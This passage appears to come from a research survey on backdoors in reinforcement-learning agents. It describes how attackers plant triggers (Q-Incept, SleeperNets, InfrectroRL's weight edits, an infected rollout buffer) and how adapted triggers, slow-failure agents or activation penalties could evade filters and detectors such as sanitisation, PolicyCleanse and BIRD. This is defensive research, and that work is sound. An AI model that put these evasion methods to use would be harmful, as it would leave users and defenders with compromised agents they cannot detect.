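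In the example, the attacker would train the agent to misbehave when it sees (2.3, 1, 0). The attacker can then add either (0.3, 0, 1) or just (0.3, 0, 0) to the clean state, because the filter produces the same result from both. The smaller addition also works on an agent with no filter, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the user has installed one.

This works only if the agent can tell the remnant from normal variation. If (2.3, 1, 0) were a common clean state, the backdoor would activate by accident and lower the clean return. The attacker can avoid this problem more easily with images, because the safe subspace contains a huge number of pictures that never occur in play. For example, the average of two clean Breakout frames lies in the safe subspace but shows two faint balls. A faint smudge in a corner can also survive the filter and still be unlike anything in a clean game,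 as a missing tile in Breakout did when Vyas and colleagues tested the filter.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the idea in Q\*bert, with a 6×6 checkerboard in the top left corner as the ordinary trigger. Sanitisation left a large, visible mark there. They compared this trigger with the adapted one over a range of thresholds for discarding directions. A threshold of 0.1 cut the ordinary trigger's attack success rate to 18% and kept the return high. With the adapted trigger, at every threshold either the attack still worked or the filter removed so much that the agent could not play.

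The 18% probably means the filter stopped the ordinary trigger completely. Q\*bert has six actions, so an agent that chose equally often among them would move right, the target action, about 17% of the time. In the same paper, TrojDRL mostly failed in Q\*bert but still had attack success rates of 15% and 23% at two poisoning rates. The contrast between the ordinary and adapted triggers is therefore stronger than it first appears.

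The test with the ordinary trigger also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. A real defender can measure the agent's return at each threshold but cannot measure attack success without knowing the trigger. They might raise the threshold until the return begins to fall, but they could not check that the trigger was gone.

The experiment covers only one game and one adapted trigger, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work elsewhere. It still refutes any general claim that a suitable threshold always exists. The paper also lists BIRD among the universal defences whose shortcomings it demonstrates, but its experiment covers only sanitisation.

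### Keeping the rewards in range

For the Q\*bert test, they planted the backdoor with Q-Incept, an attack that Guo and Huang later used to test PolicyGuard. Any attack that lets the attacker choose the trigger could use the remnant trick. Q-Incept solves the separate problem of implanting a backdoor without suspicious rewards.

TrojDRL and SleeperNets often need rewards that the environment could never produce. In Q\*bert, the rewards the agent trains on lie between 0 and 1, but these two attacks inserted values as high as 6 and as low as −5. Anyone who can see the training data can catch this by flagging every reward outside the natural range. This check has no false positives, because honest rewards never leave that range. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which weakens both attacks even if nobody is looking for them.

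Q-Incept keeps its altered rewards within the range and also changes the record of the agent's actions. It selects steps where the agent made a good choice, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns from a false record in which the target action led to a good outcome. In the paper's example, one action earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the good action is worth 99, but the altered reward is capped at 1, so it can make the target action worth only 1. If the attacker also replaces the good action with the target action in the record, the target action appears to be worth 99 + 1 = 100, and the agent prefers it.

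Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept in seven environments, using two poisoning rates in each. At the higher rate, which ranged from 0.1% to 10% depending on the environment, it reached 100% attack success in five of them: Q\*bert, Frogger, Pacman, Breakout and a simulated robot car task. It reached 93.2% in a network-defence task and 61.6% in a highway-merging task. With their rewards limited in the same way, TrojDRL and SleeperNets exceeded 90% only in Breakout. In most environments, clean returns under Q-Incept were similar to or better than under the other two attacks.

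A range check therefore catches careless attackers but not Q-Incept. A victim who trains their own agent could keep a separate log of the agent's actions and compare it with the training data. In most environments, Q-Incept changed the action in roughly half of the steps it poisoned, so the mismatch would be easy to find unless the attacker could also alter the log.

Neither check helps someone who downloads a finished policy, and some attacks leave nothing in the training data to check. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes InfrectroRL, which plants a backdoor by editing a few of the network's weights after normal training and never alters rewards.

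### What the guarantee had assumed

The adapted trigger breaks the theorem's condition that the whole trigger lie in the discarded directions, so it does not contradict the theorem. Bharti and colleagues state this condition and name it as a limitation in their conclusion. The defender cannot enforce it, because the attacker decides what the trigger looks like. The mark left in Q\*bert suggests that even an ordinary patch can break the condition by accident.

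A small breach is enough to make the guarantee useless. The method of the original proof also covers a trigger that leaves a remnant of length r, but it adds another term to the bound:

L · r / (1 − γ)²

With r = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, this is 3,000 times L, while the largest possible return is only 100. The Lipschitz condition also doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds to the remnant. Raising the target action's probability from 0 to 1 changes the action probabilities by a total of 2, so a policy with L = 2/0.3, or about 6.7, can make that change over a distance of 0.3.

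*ORAN-DEFEND*, which adapts sanitisation to mobile networks, measures how the filter behaves when the condition fails. Its agent observes eight measurements of a radio connection over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, and the filter keeps 20 directions. At this size, the filter can run in real time. The researchers first restricted the triggers of four attacks to the discarded directions, and the filter restored all of the lost return. The algebra nearly guarantees this result, because the researchers had already removed every part of the triggers that the filter would let through.

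They then used the full triggers, which changed measurements the agent relies on so that the connection looked worse than it was. They calculated what share of each trigger lay in the discarded directions by dividing the length of that part by the length of the whole. For (0.3, 0, 1), the share would be 1/√1.09, or 95.8%. The table gives these shares and the percentage of lost return that two types of filter restored.

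| Attack | Share of trigger in discarded directions | Return restored by projection | Return restored by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection worked only when almost all of the trigger lay in the discarded directions. The researchers conclude that only the share of the trigger in those directions determines how much return the filter restores. This fits their four attacks but would probably not hold for an attacker who trains the agent on the part of the trigger that survives projection. For BadRL's trigger, the share is 98.5%, but the surviving part still has 17% of the original length, and an attacker could try to build a backdoor around it.

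They also tested a detector that raises an alarm when an observation lies unusually far from its projection. Its AUROC, a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.98 to 1.00 on the restricted triggers but only 0.52 to 0.62 on the full SleeperNets, Q-Incept and TrojDRL triggers. The three-number example shows how an attacker could deliberately avoid this alarm. The observation (2.3, 1, 1) is a distance of 1 from the plane and would raise the alarm, but (2.3, 1, 0) lies in the plane and activates the same backdoor.

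The defender also needs to be sure that the states used to build the filter contain no triggers. When 10% of them did, the return restored after the full BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to 0%. The trigger had become part of the normal variation, so the filter preserved it.

### Better filters, secret filters and random filters

The autoencoder in the table is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The researchers trained it only on clean data. Projection uses a flat subspace, but an autoencoder can follow a curved surface that fits the clean states more closely. The autoencoder might remove the two faint balls in an averaged Breakout frame, which projection would leave in. It restored at least 94.7% of the lost return for every attack, which makes it the most promising repair so far.

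However, *ORAN-DEFEND* does not test an attacker who adapts to the autoencoder. The attacker could train a similar autoencoder on clean data, pass triggers through it and train the agent on what remains of them, as in Q\*bert. A better filter may leave less of the trigger and make it harder to learn, but a fixed filter is safe only if its output contains no useful information about whether the trigger was present.

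Neither Rathbun and colleagues nor *ORAN-DEFEND* tests whether the defender could keep the filter secret. Secrecy would be difficult in a public game, because an attacker can collect similar clean states and calculate nearly the same directions. The defender could hide the threshold, but in Q\*bert the adapted trigger worked at every threshold that left the agent able to play. Secrecy should help more when the defender's clean data are private, such as recordings from inside a factory. Even then, the attacker needs similar data to train a useful policy and could use them to approximate the filter.

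A random filter would at least prevent the attacker from knowing the exact remnant in advance. Suppose the defender keeps each safe direction with 90% probability and draws a new selection at every step. The remnant would lose 10% of its squared length on average, which shortens it by only about 5%. Clean observations would shrink by the same proportion, so the agent's normal play might suffer as much as the backdoor. The attacker could also train the agent on remnants from many random filters, much as Huang and colleagues trained their robot on a family of patches.

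Adding random noise involves a similar trade-off. In the three-number example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first number would partly hide the remnant. Even if the agent knew that the clean value was 2 and that the trigger appeared half of the time, it could tell triggered observations from clean ones with only 69% accuracy. But an Atari agent sees four frames at once. If all four contained the remnant and had independent noise, averaging them would raise the accuracy to 84%. A stronger trigger would also leave a larger remnant, up to the limit set by the brightest pixel value. The defender would need more noise to hide it, which would also obscure the details the agent uses to play.

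## Triggers made from ordinary scenery, and detection from neural activations

A filter has to let the ball, the paddle and the bricks through to keep the game playable, so an attacker can build a trigger from these objects. Researchers call this an in-distribution trigger. Its elements normally occur in the environment, but their combination almost never does.

### What counts as in-distribution

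*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced in-distribution triggers and defined them strictly. A trigger is in-distribution if the unmodified environment can produce the observations containing it, and simple if it cannot. TrojDRL's grey patch is a simple trigger, because Breakout never draws a grey square in the corner. A ball with a particular position, speed and direction would be an in-distribution trigger.

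Under this definition, a filter that leaves all normal observations unchanged cannot remove the trigger, because the triggered observations are also in Ω. A filter learned from a limited sample might alter some rare scenes, including the trigger, but it would also alter harmless ones.

State sanitisation also lets through many scenes that never occur in play, including some that contain only ordinary elements. Suppose the first number in an observation is 1 when a left-hand lamp is on, and the second is 1 when a right-hand lamp is on. If clean states include (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the filter keeps both directions, so it passes (1, 1, 0) unchanged even if the two lamps have never been on together.

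Belonging to Ω is not enough to make a trigger useful, as another of Ashcraft and Karra's examples shows. In the game Pursuit, four agents try to surround a moving target. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one of them to get within one step of surrounding the target and then hold back. The trigger is being one step away, which happens in every successful hunt, so the agent would fail at its normal task too, though they do not report its clean performance. In their 2024 study, Vyas and colleagues therefore also require that the combination be exceedingly rare in normal operation and that the attacker be able to bring it about.

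### A missing tile in Breakout

That study tested sanitisation on a trigger taken from Breakout's scenery, a single tile missing from the wall. It planted the backdoor with TrojDRL's strong targeted attack, then ran the code that Bharti and colleagues had published on both this trigger and a white 3×3 square in the top left corner.

The filter removed the white square. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, reports that this took about 21,000 clean samples. When the trigger was the missing tile, the filter did not clearly improve the agent's score at any sample size from 2,048 to 36,864.

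Changing the number of directions the filter keeps made little difference either. About 20,000 were enough to restore the score with the white square. With the missing tile, the score rose slightly when the filter kept more than 25,000 directions, but a filter that keeps that many of the 28,224 removes very little, so the rise probably has some other cause.

The gap is still visible in the filtered picture, most likely because tiles also disappear in clean play when the ball hits them, so the filter treats changes in those pixels as normal.

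The scores alone would be weaker evidence, because the unfiltered score comes from an agent with the white-square backdoor, and there is no score for the missing-tile agent without the filter, or with the filter and no trigger. The filter could have harmed that agent's play in some other way, but the visible gap makes it much more likely that the trigger got through.

Vyas and colleagues write that the game's mechanics make the missing tile practically impossible. That puts it outside Ω, so it is not an in-distribution trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. Evidently, a trigger can survive projection without being a possible scene, as long as it changes pixels that normally change. A defender could exploit this impossibility with a program that follows the game and flags any tile that vanishes without the ball touching it. Such a check is easy to write for Breakout but very hard to write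 for a road scene, and it would not catch a trigger that the environment can produce by itself.

### Comparing activations in a grid world

Vyas and colleagues propose looking inside the policy network instead. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and the last layer turns these numbers into action probabilities. If a trigger changes the agent's action probabilities, it must change some activations, however ordinary the scene looks. But the new activations need not be unusual, because the agent may take the same action in normal play.

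They tested the idea in LavaWorld, a grid world that Ashcraft and Karra had adapted for their attack. The agent sees a 7×7 window of the grid and has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. Each episode contains a river of lava with one gap and an extra line of three lava squares, and their positions vary. The trigger is a cross formed by the line and the river. The unmodified environment can produce this cross by chance, so it meets the strict definition.

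Ashcraft and Karra's backdoored agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the cross and walked into the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it. Vyas and colleagues trained their own version for 60 million frames. When the cross was present, they rewarded the agent for entering the lava and penalised it for moving to the goal. Without the cross, their agent and one without a backdoor both reached the goal about 95% of the time.

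They then recorded the activations of 256 neurons in the backdoored agent's network. One set of recordings covered 3,682 steps with the goal in view, and the other covered 3,219 steps with the cross in view, each from 1,000 episodes. Some neurons' activations stayed close to zero when the agent saw the goal but varied widely when it saw the cross.

A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, showed significant differences in nearly every neuron. Vyas suggests this may be due to the large sample, since even tiny differences become significant with enough data. Steps from the same episode also tend to resemble each other, which makes the test overstate the evidence. The large differences in particular neurons are therefore more informative than the number of significant results.

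Even those large differences might not come from the backdoor. A cross of lava and a green square are different scenes, so they would produce different activations in any agent. Vyas and colleagues had an honest agent available but compared activations only in the backdoored one. If the honest agent's activations change just as much when it sees a cross, a detector that uses these differences will also flag honest agents in rare but harmless scenes.

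### A detector trained on clean episodes

Vyas and colleagues' detector learns only what normal activations look like, so it needs no poisoned examples, unlike the clustering that Kiourti and colleagues tried. Vyas and colleagues calculated a normal range for each of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes. They tried nine versions of the range, with different percentiles as limits. The detector flags an episode if the number of activations outside their normal ranges exceeds a threshold.

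The version with the best F1 score used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. Each neuron therefore falls outside this range in about 4% of clean steps. With 64 neurons, a clean step has 2.6 unusual activations on average, which the threshold has to allow for.

This version flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without one. Its F1 score was 0.94 and its AUROC was 0.96. The other versions had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98, so the exact percentiles matter little. The detector needs very little computing power because it only compares numbers with fixed limits.

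These rates give the F1 score of 0.94 if half of the episodes contain a trigger. Real attacks would be much rarer. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for each correct one. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control of a car to a human driver. If each trip counted as an episode, this would happen needlessly on about 3% of clean trips.

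The alarm may also come too late. These results are for whole episodes. The detector uses only 64 neurons but has thresholds of up to 80, which makes sense only if the count accumulates over several steps. In the earlier recordings, the cross was in view for an average of 3.2 steps per episode, which leaves little time before the agent enters the lava. Vyas and colleagues do not report how often the detector raises the alarm before that happens.

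It is also unclear how the researchers chose 64 of the 256 neurons. In the thesis, Vyas recommends using the neurons whose activations differ most between the trigger and the goal, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not identify these neurons. If the researchers chose them this way, they used information about the trigger before fitting the detector to clean episodes, and the detector's scores may overstate its performance.

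### Wider use and adaptive attackers

The results come from one trigger in one small environment. An agent in traffic would meet far more varied situations, so its normal activation ranges would probably be wider, which would make triggers easier to hide. New but harmless situations could still cause false alarms. More clean data would help with these but could widen the ranges further.

The defender also needs access to the network's weights, so they can't use this method on a policy that runs on somebody else's server. Guo and Huang and Yu and colleagues avoid this requirement by monitoring the agent's behaviour instead.

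Detecting the trigger does not remove the backdoor, so the user needs a safe fallback every time the trigger appears. An attacker could also keep the agent out of action by showing the trigger repeatedly. Vyas leaves removing the backdoor to future work, and suggests isolating the malicious behaviour, training the agent to unlearn it, and then reinforcing normal play.

Defenders can also examine an agent before deployment. Vyas and colleagues describe TrojAI, a US government competition that supplied 300 agents from a similar lava world for training and testing detectors. One successful method measured how strongly each part of the observation affected the agent's estimates of advantage. This method relies on many example agents, which someone who has downloaded a single driving policy is unlikely to have.

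The most important missing test is against an adaptive attacker. Vyas and colleagues assume a sophisticated attacker who controls training, but they did not train their backdoored agent to evade the detector. An attacker could penalise unusual activations whenever the trigger is present, while still rewarding the target action. The detector checks each neuron separately, so it would miss an unusual combination of individually normal activations. Entering lava also takes the same forward step as reaching the goal, so the attacker could try to reproduce the activations that normally accompany that step.

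This might be difficult because the network still has to distinguish the cross from ordinary lava, and the penalty could weaken the backdoor or harm normal play. A defender could make it harder by monitoring several layers and looking at combinations of neurons. Nobody appears to have published a test of a reinforcement-learning policy trained this way. Vyas's thesis, which came out a year after the original study, does not include one.

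### TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL

In the 2025 paper *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues argue that defences based on observations are inherently limited and that activation analysis is more promising. They also introduce two attacks, TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL, which would have been useful for testing that claim, but they did not run either attack against an activation-based detector or state sanitisation.

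TrojanentRL is an attack hidden in the training software. It replaces the rollout buffer, which stores recent observations, actions and rewards until the next update. The malicious version detects a white trigger in the corner of the image and changes the rewards to favour the target action. Any agent trained with this software can acquire the backdoor, even if its owner changes the network and retrains from scratch.

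The attack worked about as well as TrojDRL in six Atari games. The agent took the target action in 97% to 100% of triggered states in three of the games, but in only 23% to 31% in the other three. Vyas and colleagues did not test the attack against defences that retrain the agent, such as SHINE and BIRD. They call it completely robust against these defences because they assume the defender retrains with the same infected software. A defender who uses a clean copy of the buffer would break that assumption.

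InfrectroRL's attacker edits a path of neurons in a trained network, one in each layer. The first neuron responds only to the trigger's location and stays near zero unless the trigger is there. When it activates, the other neurons on the path amplify the signal until the network selects the target action. In the same six games, the attack succeeded in more than 99% of triggered states. Without the trigger, the agent's performance was 85% to 100% of that of an agent with no backdoor.

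Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL against SHINE and BIRD in three games. The table shows the average scores after each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences worked against TrojDRL and failed against InfrectroRL. SHINE's failure is surprising because InfrectroRL uses a fixed patch, the kind of trigger SHINE was designed to find. Vyas and colleagues do not report whether SHINE missed the patch or found it and failed to retrain the agent. Retraining could fail if the amplified signal makes the agent almost certain to choose the target action, because it would then rarely try other actions and could not learn that they are better.

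The BIRD result comes closest to testing an activation-based defence. BIRD uses activations to decide which neurons to reset, but only after reconstructing a possible trigger, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a detector that monitors activations directly would work.

Vyas and colleagues' detector might also miss InfrectroRL. The first neuron on the path is nearly inactive in clean play, so the trigger would push its activation far outside the normal range. But the detector counts unusual activations without measuring their size, and a few more might not raise the count above the threshold. A detector that checked for large activations in normally inactive neurons should do better, provided it monitored a neuron on the path.

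The thesis left out sanitisation because, Vyas reports, small changes to a trigger had been enough to get past it in preliminary experiments, and Vyas expects the same of the new attacks. That is plausible if the attacker changes the trigger. But both attacks used white patches, and sanitisation had removed a white patch in the Breakout experiment, so it might well stop the attacks as published.

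Vyas and colleagues also recommend a simpler precaution, which is to check where the software and the model came from. InfrectroRL's attacker downloads a genuine model, edits it and uploads the altered copy under a similar name. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the original developer published would reveal the change. This check would not help if the developer were the attacker, or if the weights changed afterwards. The thesis simulates such a later change with InfRLhammer, an attack that exploits faults in a computer's memory to replace parts of a network during use. An activation monitor might have an advantage against InfRLhammer because the defender could record the normal ranges before the attack, but Vyas tested the attack only against SHINE and BIRD.

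## Searching for the trigger: PolicyCleanse, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse

SHINE can be used only after an attack, and an activation detector raises an alarm only when the trigger appears. A defender who has just downloaded a policy has no recorded attack to study, but can try to set off the backdoor before deployment. The defender searches for an opponent's behaviour, or a change to the observation, that makes an otherwise good agent fail, and treats it as the likely trigger.

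### An opponent trained to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, designed a search for two-player games and backdoors like BackdooRL's. The defender has to run the agent and see its rewards, but doesn't need its weights to detect a backdoor. They use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that profits when the suspect agent does badly. The opponent acts for N steps and then stands still for another M. If R_t is the suspect agent's reward at step t, the opponent learns to maximise

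−(R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_{N−1}) + γᴺB

where B is 1,000 if the agent does badly during the M steps of waiting, and −1,000 otherwise. The wait is necessary because a losing policy takes time to show. In preliminary tests, its rewards became clearly abnormal only after about 40 steps, so Guo and colleagues set M to 50. They set N to 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids.

A humanoid does badly if it falls over. An ant does badly if its total reward falls below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the defender records the ant's total reward against an idle opponent 500 times and goes 4 × 1.4826 median absolute deviations below the median. If the median is 50 and half of the totals lie within 5 of it, the cutoff is 50 − 4 × 1.4826 × 5, or about 20.

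The starting position affects whether a backdoor activates, so PolicyCleanse trains separate opponents from different random starts and calls the agent backdoored if any of them succeeds. This correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games. The lack of false alarms is reassuring because clean agents have weaknesses too, like the runner in the EDGE experiments that stumbled when its opponent fell over on purpose.

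In one test, three random starts were enough to find every backdoor, but some backdoors need many more. For the ants whose backdoors were hardest to find, which stood still or moved at random when triggered, the search succeeded from as few as 11.6% of starts. At that rate, three starts would find the backdoor only 31% of the time, and the defender would need 38 for a 99% chance.

In several games, the sequences that the search finds look close to the real trigger, and they cause a similar collapse. To remove the backdoor, the defender takes the episodes in which the agent failed and replaces its action at each step n with the one that leads to the most reward:

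â_n = argmax_a (R_n + γR_{n+1} + γ²R_{n+2} + …)

The agent then learns to imitate a mix of these corrected episodes and normal ones, which does require access to its weights. This unlearning worked better in every game than BackdooRL's remedy, which was ordinary further training, though in the worst case the agent's win rate was only about 3% higher.

### An attack that fails slowly

Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows their method and makes the agent fail more slowly. This attacker stops training BackdooRL's losing policy once its return has dropped to a chosen level, builds the backdoored agent and runs PolicyCleanse on it. If PolicyCleanse finds a trigger within 5,000 iterations, the attacker tries a milder level next, and a harsher one if it doesn't. Each round halves the range of possible levels, which starts at −1,000 to 1,000. Narrowing it to less than 1 takes 11 rounds,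 in line with the 10 to 13 that Guo and colleagues report.

In a test with one agent per game, the adapted attack escaped detection in all four games. The paper describes its method as "sensitive to the adaptive attack" but concludes that attackers have little incentive to use one, because it makes the backdoor weaker and less stealthy. The attack's effectiveness fell by more than 19.6% in every game, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail.

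The data support the claim that the evasive attack is weak in three of the games: You Shall Not Pass, Sumo and Run to Goal with ants. Triggered agents in these games failed only about as often as agents without a backdoor, so the attacker lost nearly all of the backdoor's effect by evading the search. The data don't support the claim for Run to Goal with humanoids. The attack there apparently kept a useful part of its effect and still escaped detection, so a defender relying on PolicyCleanse would have accepted that agent.

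The claim about stealth, that a slower failure gives people more time to notice and take control, is less convincing. An agent that used to fail in 50 steps would now take 57 to 80, and whether anyone could react in the extra time depends on how long a step lasts. A gradual decline may also look more like ordinary bad play than a sudden fall does.

An attack that makes the agent fail late can still be strong. The paper suggests that the adapted attack is weak partly because the agent's network has limited memory and forgets the losing behavior. That limit comes from BackdooRL's design, and an attacker could instead train an agent to play normally for 60 steps after the trigger, past the end of the 50-step wait, and then fail quickly. The network would have to remember the trigger for longer, and the paper did not test whether it could. The defender could wait longer, but each trial would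 then take more time and include more ordinary failures.

### BIRD and the value network

BIRD takes advantage of a side effect of poisoned rewards. The attacker rewards the agent for taking the target action when the trigger is visible, so the value network, which estimates future rewards, should learn to expect a high return in triggered states. Chen and colleagues therefore search for the change Δ to the observation that raises this estimate the most:

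maximise Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a) − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂D(Δ)

As in SHINE, ρ(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s. ‖Δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of all pixel changes, which favours small triggers. D(Δ) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels of Δ, which favours dense triggers. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two penalties. If a 3×3 patch raises each of its pixels by 1, D is 12, because 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle the patch's border. If the same nine pixels are scattered so that no two are neighbours, D is 36.

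Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each change has to lie between −1 and 1. BIRD ensures this by drawing a random number p between 0 and 1 for each pixel, from a beta distribution, and using 2p − 1 as the change. A network f sets the shape of the distribution, and the final change to a pixel is

Δ = 2α / (2α + f(s)) − 1

where α is a constant. An output of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and an output of 2α darkens it by 0.5. The output depends on the state, so BIRD can in principle represent a trigger that moves.

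The defender then adds Δ to every observation in the clean environment and calculates

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

A clean agent should do no worse with Δ, because its value network learned from real rewards. BIRD calls the agent backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower. In Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21, an agent that wins by 20 without Δ and loses by 20 with it has a φ of −40/42, or −0.95. If it loses by 10 instead, φ is −0.71 and BIRD does not flag it.

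They tested five backdoored and five clean agents for each of nine attacks. The detector's F1 score was 1 for StarCraft teams trained with COMA, 0.909 for Qbert and 0.667 for You Shall Not Pass. The last score is no better than a detector would get by calling all ten agents backdoored. Judging agents by the size of the restored trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, scored lower in all three cases, at 0.347, 0.571 and 0.263.

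For the repair, they found that retraining on the restored trigger often leaves the real one working. However, the two triggers strongly activate many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most to the restored trigger, then retrains the agent:

maximise J(π′, E_Δ) while keeping KL(π′(·|s) ‖ π̃(·|s)) ≤ ε on clean states

where E_Δ is the clean environment with the restored trigger added. The table shows the results with the real trigger. The Atari figures are scores under TrojDRL's untargeted attack, and the rest are percentages of games won.

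| Task | Trigger present: before | After BIRD | No trigger: before | After BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 543 | 610 | 529 |
| Qbert | 150 | 12,694 | 13,488 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 146 | 1,686 | 1,719 | 1,741 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 6.5 | 70.9 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5 | 46.7 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
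| Sumo (humanoids) | 11.2 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 27.2 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 22.5 | 43.1 | 49.7 | 44.2 |

Resetting the neurons is essential. Without it, the COMA team won only 6.7% of its battles after retraining, and the Qbert agent scored zero. BIRD also did much better than state sanitisation, which left the Breakout agent with about 140 points whether or not the trigger was present. This supports the suspicion raised by the comparison with SHINE that the sanitisation filter can damage normal play.

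### Two adaptive tests of BIRD

Both of Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests use Space Invaders. In one, the attacker changes the trigger's shape and position from state to state. Even after careful tuning, this lowered the agent's score only from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one. They leave better moving triggers to future work and conclude that BIRD's design should handle them, but they never tested this on a moving trigger that worked. The attack's result resembles that of the failed attempt in Pong but doesn't independently confirm it, because two members of the team also worked on SHINE.

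In the other test, which targets the neuron reset, the attacker penalises large weights during training so that no neuron responds unusually strongly to the trigger. The repair raised the agents' score with the trigger present from 170 to 512 and lowered their clean score from 582 to 563. Chen and colleagues conclude that BIRD is robust to this attack, and these scores support that conclusion for the repair. The adaptation also weakened the attack, since the trigger removed 71% of the clean score, compared with 97% in the main experiment.

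They report only the repair, though, and the detector might have missed the weaker backdoor. The largest possible difference in return can hardly be smaller than the agent's clean score of 582. If the restored trigger does as much damage as the real one, φ is no lower than (170 − 582)/582, or −0.71, which doesn't reach the threshold of −0.9, so a defender who followed the procedure would never begin the repair. Chen and colleagues recommend a less strict threshold for agents that play below their best, but these agents played almost normally without the trigger. A less strict threshold would catch them, at the risk of more false alarms.

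### Value estimates that mislead the search

An attacker can also interfere with the value network, for example by supplying a backdoored policy with a value network that has no backdoor. The basic search would then have no signal to guide it to the trigger. Training a new value network in the clean environment would not help, since the trigger never appears there. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility and discuss how to extend BIRD to handle it.

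Some existing attacks may cause the same problem even though they weren't designed to. InfrectroRL never poisons a reward, so the value network may have learned nothing about the trigger, which could explain why BIRD failed against this attack. BackdooRL plants its backdoor through imitation, which also doesn't train the value network to assign the trigger a high value. BIRD scored 0.667 against BackdooRL in You Shall Not Pass.

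SleeperNets may even reverse the signal. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, it replaces the reward for the target action in a triggered state with 1 − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The expected return is then

Q = 1 − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1

If a clean state has a value of 20, the same state with the trigger has a value of only 1, so a search for the highest value would move away from the trigger.

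Rathbun and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that defences like BIRD work however the backdoor was planted, but that their success depends on the trigger, so an attacker who can choose the trigger can break each of them. Their only evidence is their test of state sanitisation in Q\*bert.

The objection is still plausible, because BIRD's penalties favour small, dense patterns and an attacker could use a large or scattered one. But success against sanitisation is weak evidence for the objection, because that attack relied on the filter, and BIRD has none. The attacker would have to find a trigger that BIRD's search misses. BIRD also seems to depend more on how the attacker planted the backdoor than Rathbun and colleagues suppose, judging by their own formula for SleeperNets.

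### Tree search in place of a trained opponent

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, look for harmful sequences of opponent actions, as PolicyCleanse does, but without training an opponent. The defender needs a simulator but not the agent's weights. With r_t for the agent's reward, they search for the opponent's actions a₁, …, a_T that

maximise E[−(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T)]

They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. It tries an action, simulates what follows, and stores the result in a tree of possible sequences. It then spends more of its trials on the branches that hurt the agent most. After each trial, it updates the value of an opponent action to

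Q(s_t, a_t) = −r_t + γ max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)

so a harmful sequence raises the value of every action that leads to it.

An ant or humanoid can move in infinitely many ways, so the search can't try every action. It sometimes picks an action at random, and otherwise picks one that is closer to the best action so far than to any other it has tried. For example, if it has tried 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.6 did the most damage, its next non-random pick will be between 0.4 and 0.75.

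The table shows how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes, over 500 random starts. In the mobile-network simulations, the agent assigns phones to base stations, and the trigger is a sequence of signals from a malicious phone.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
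| Mobile network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

No method flagged normal play. For ants, the opponent that PolicyCleanse trained did barely better than random movements. But PolicyCleanse improves with more training, and its original tests allowed at least twice as many iterations.

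Plan2Cleanse never retrains the agent. After deployment, it compares the opponent's actions with the dangerous ones it has found. If one is close enough, it simulates several possible replies over the next H steps and chooses the one with the highest

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H

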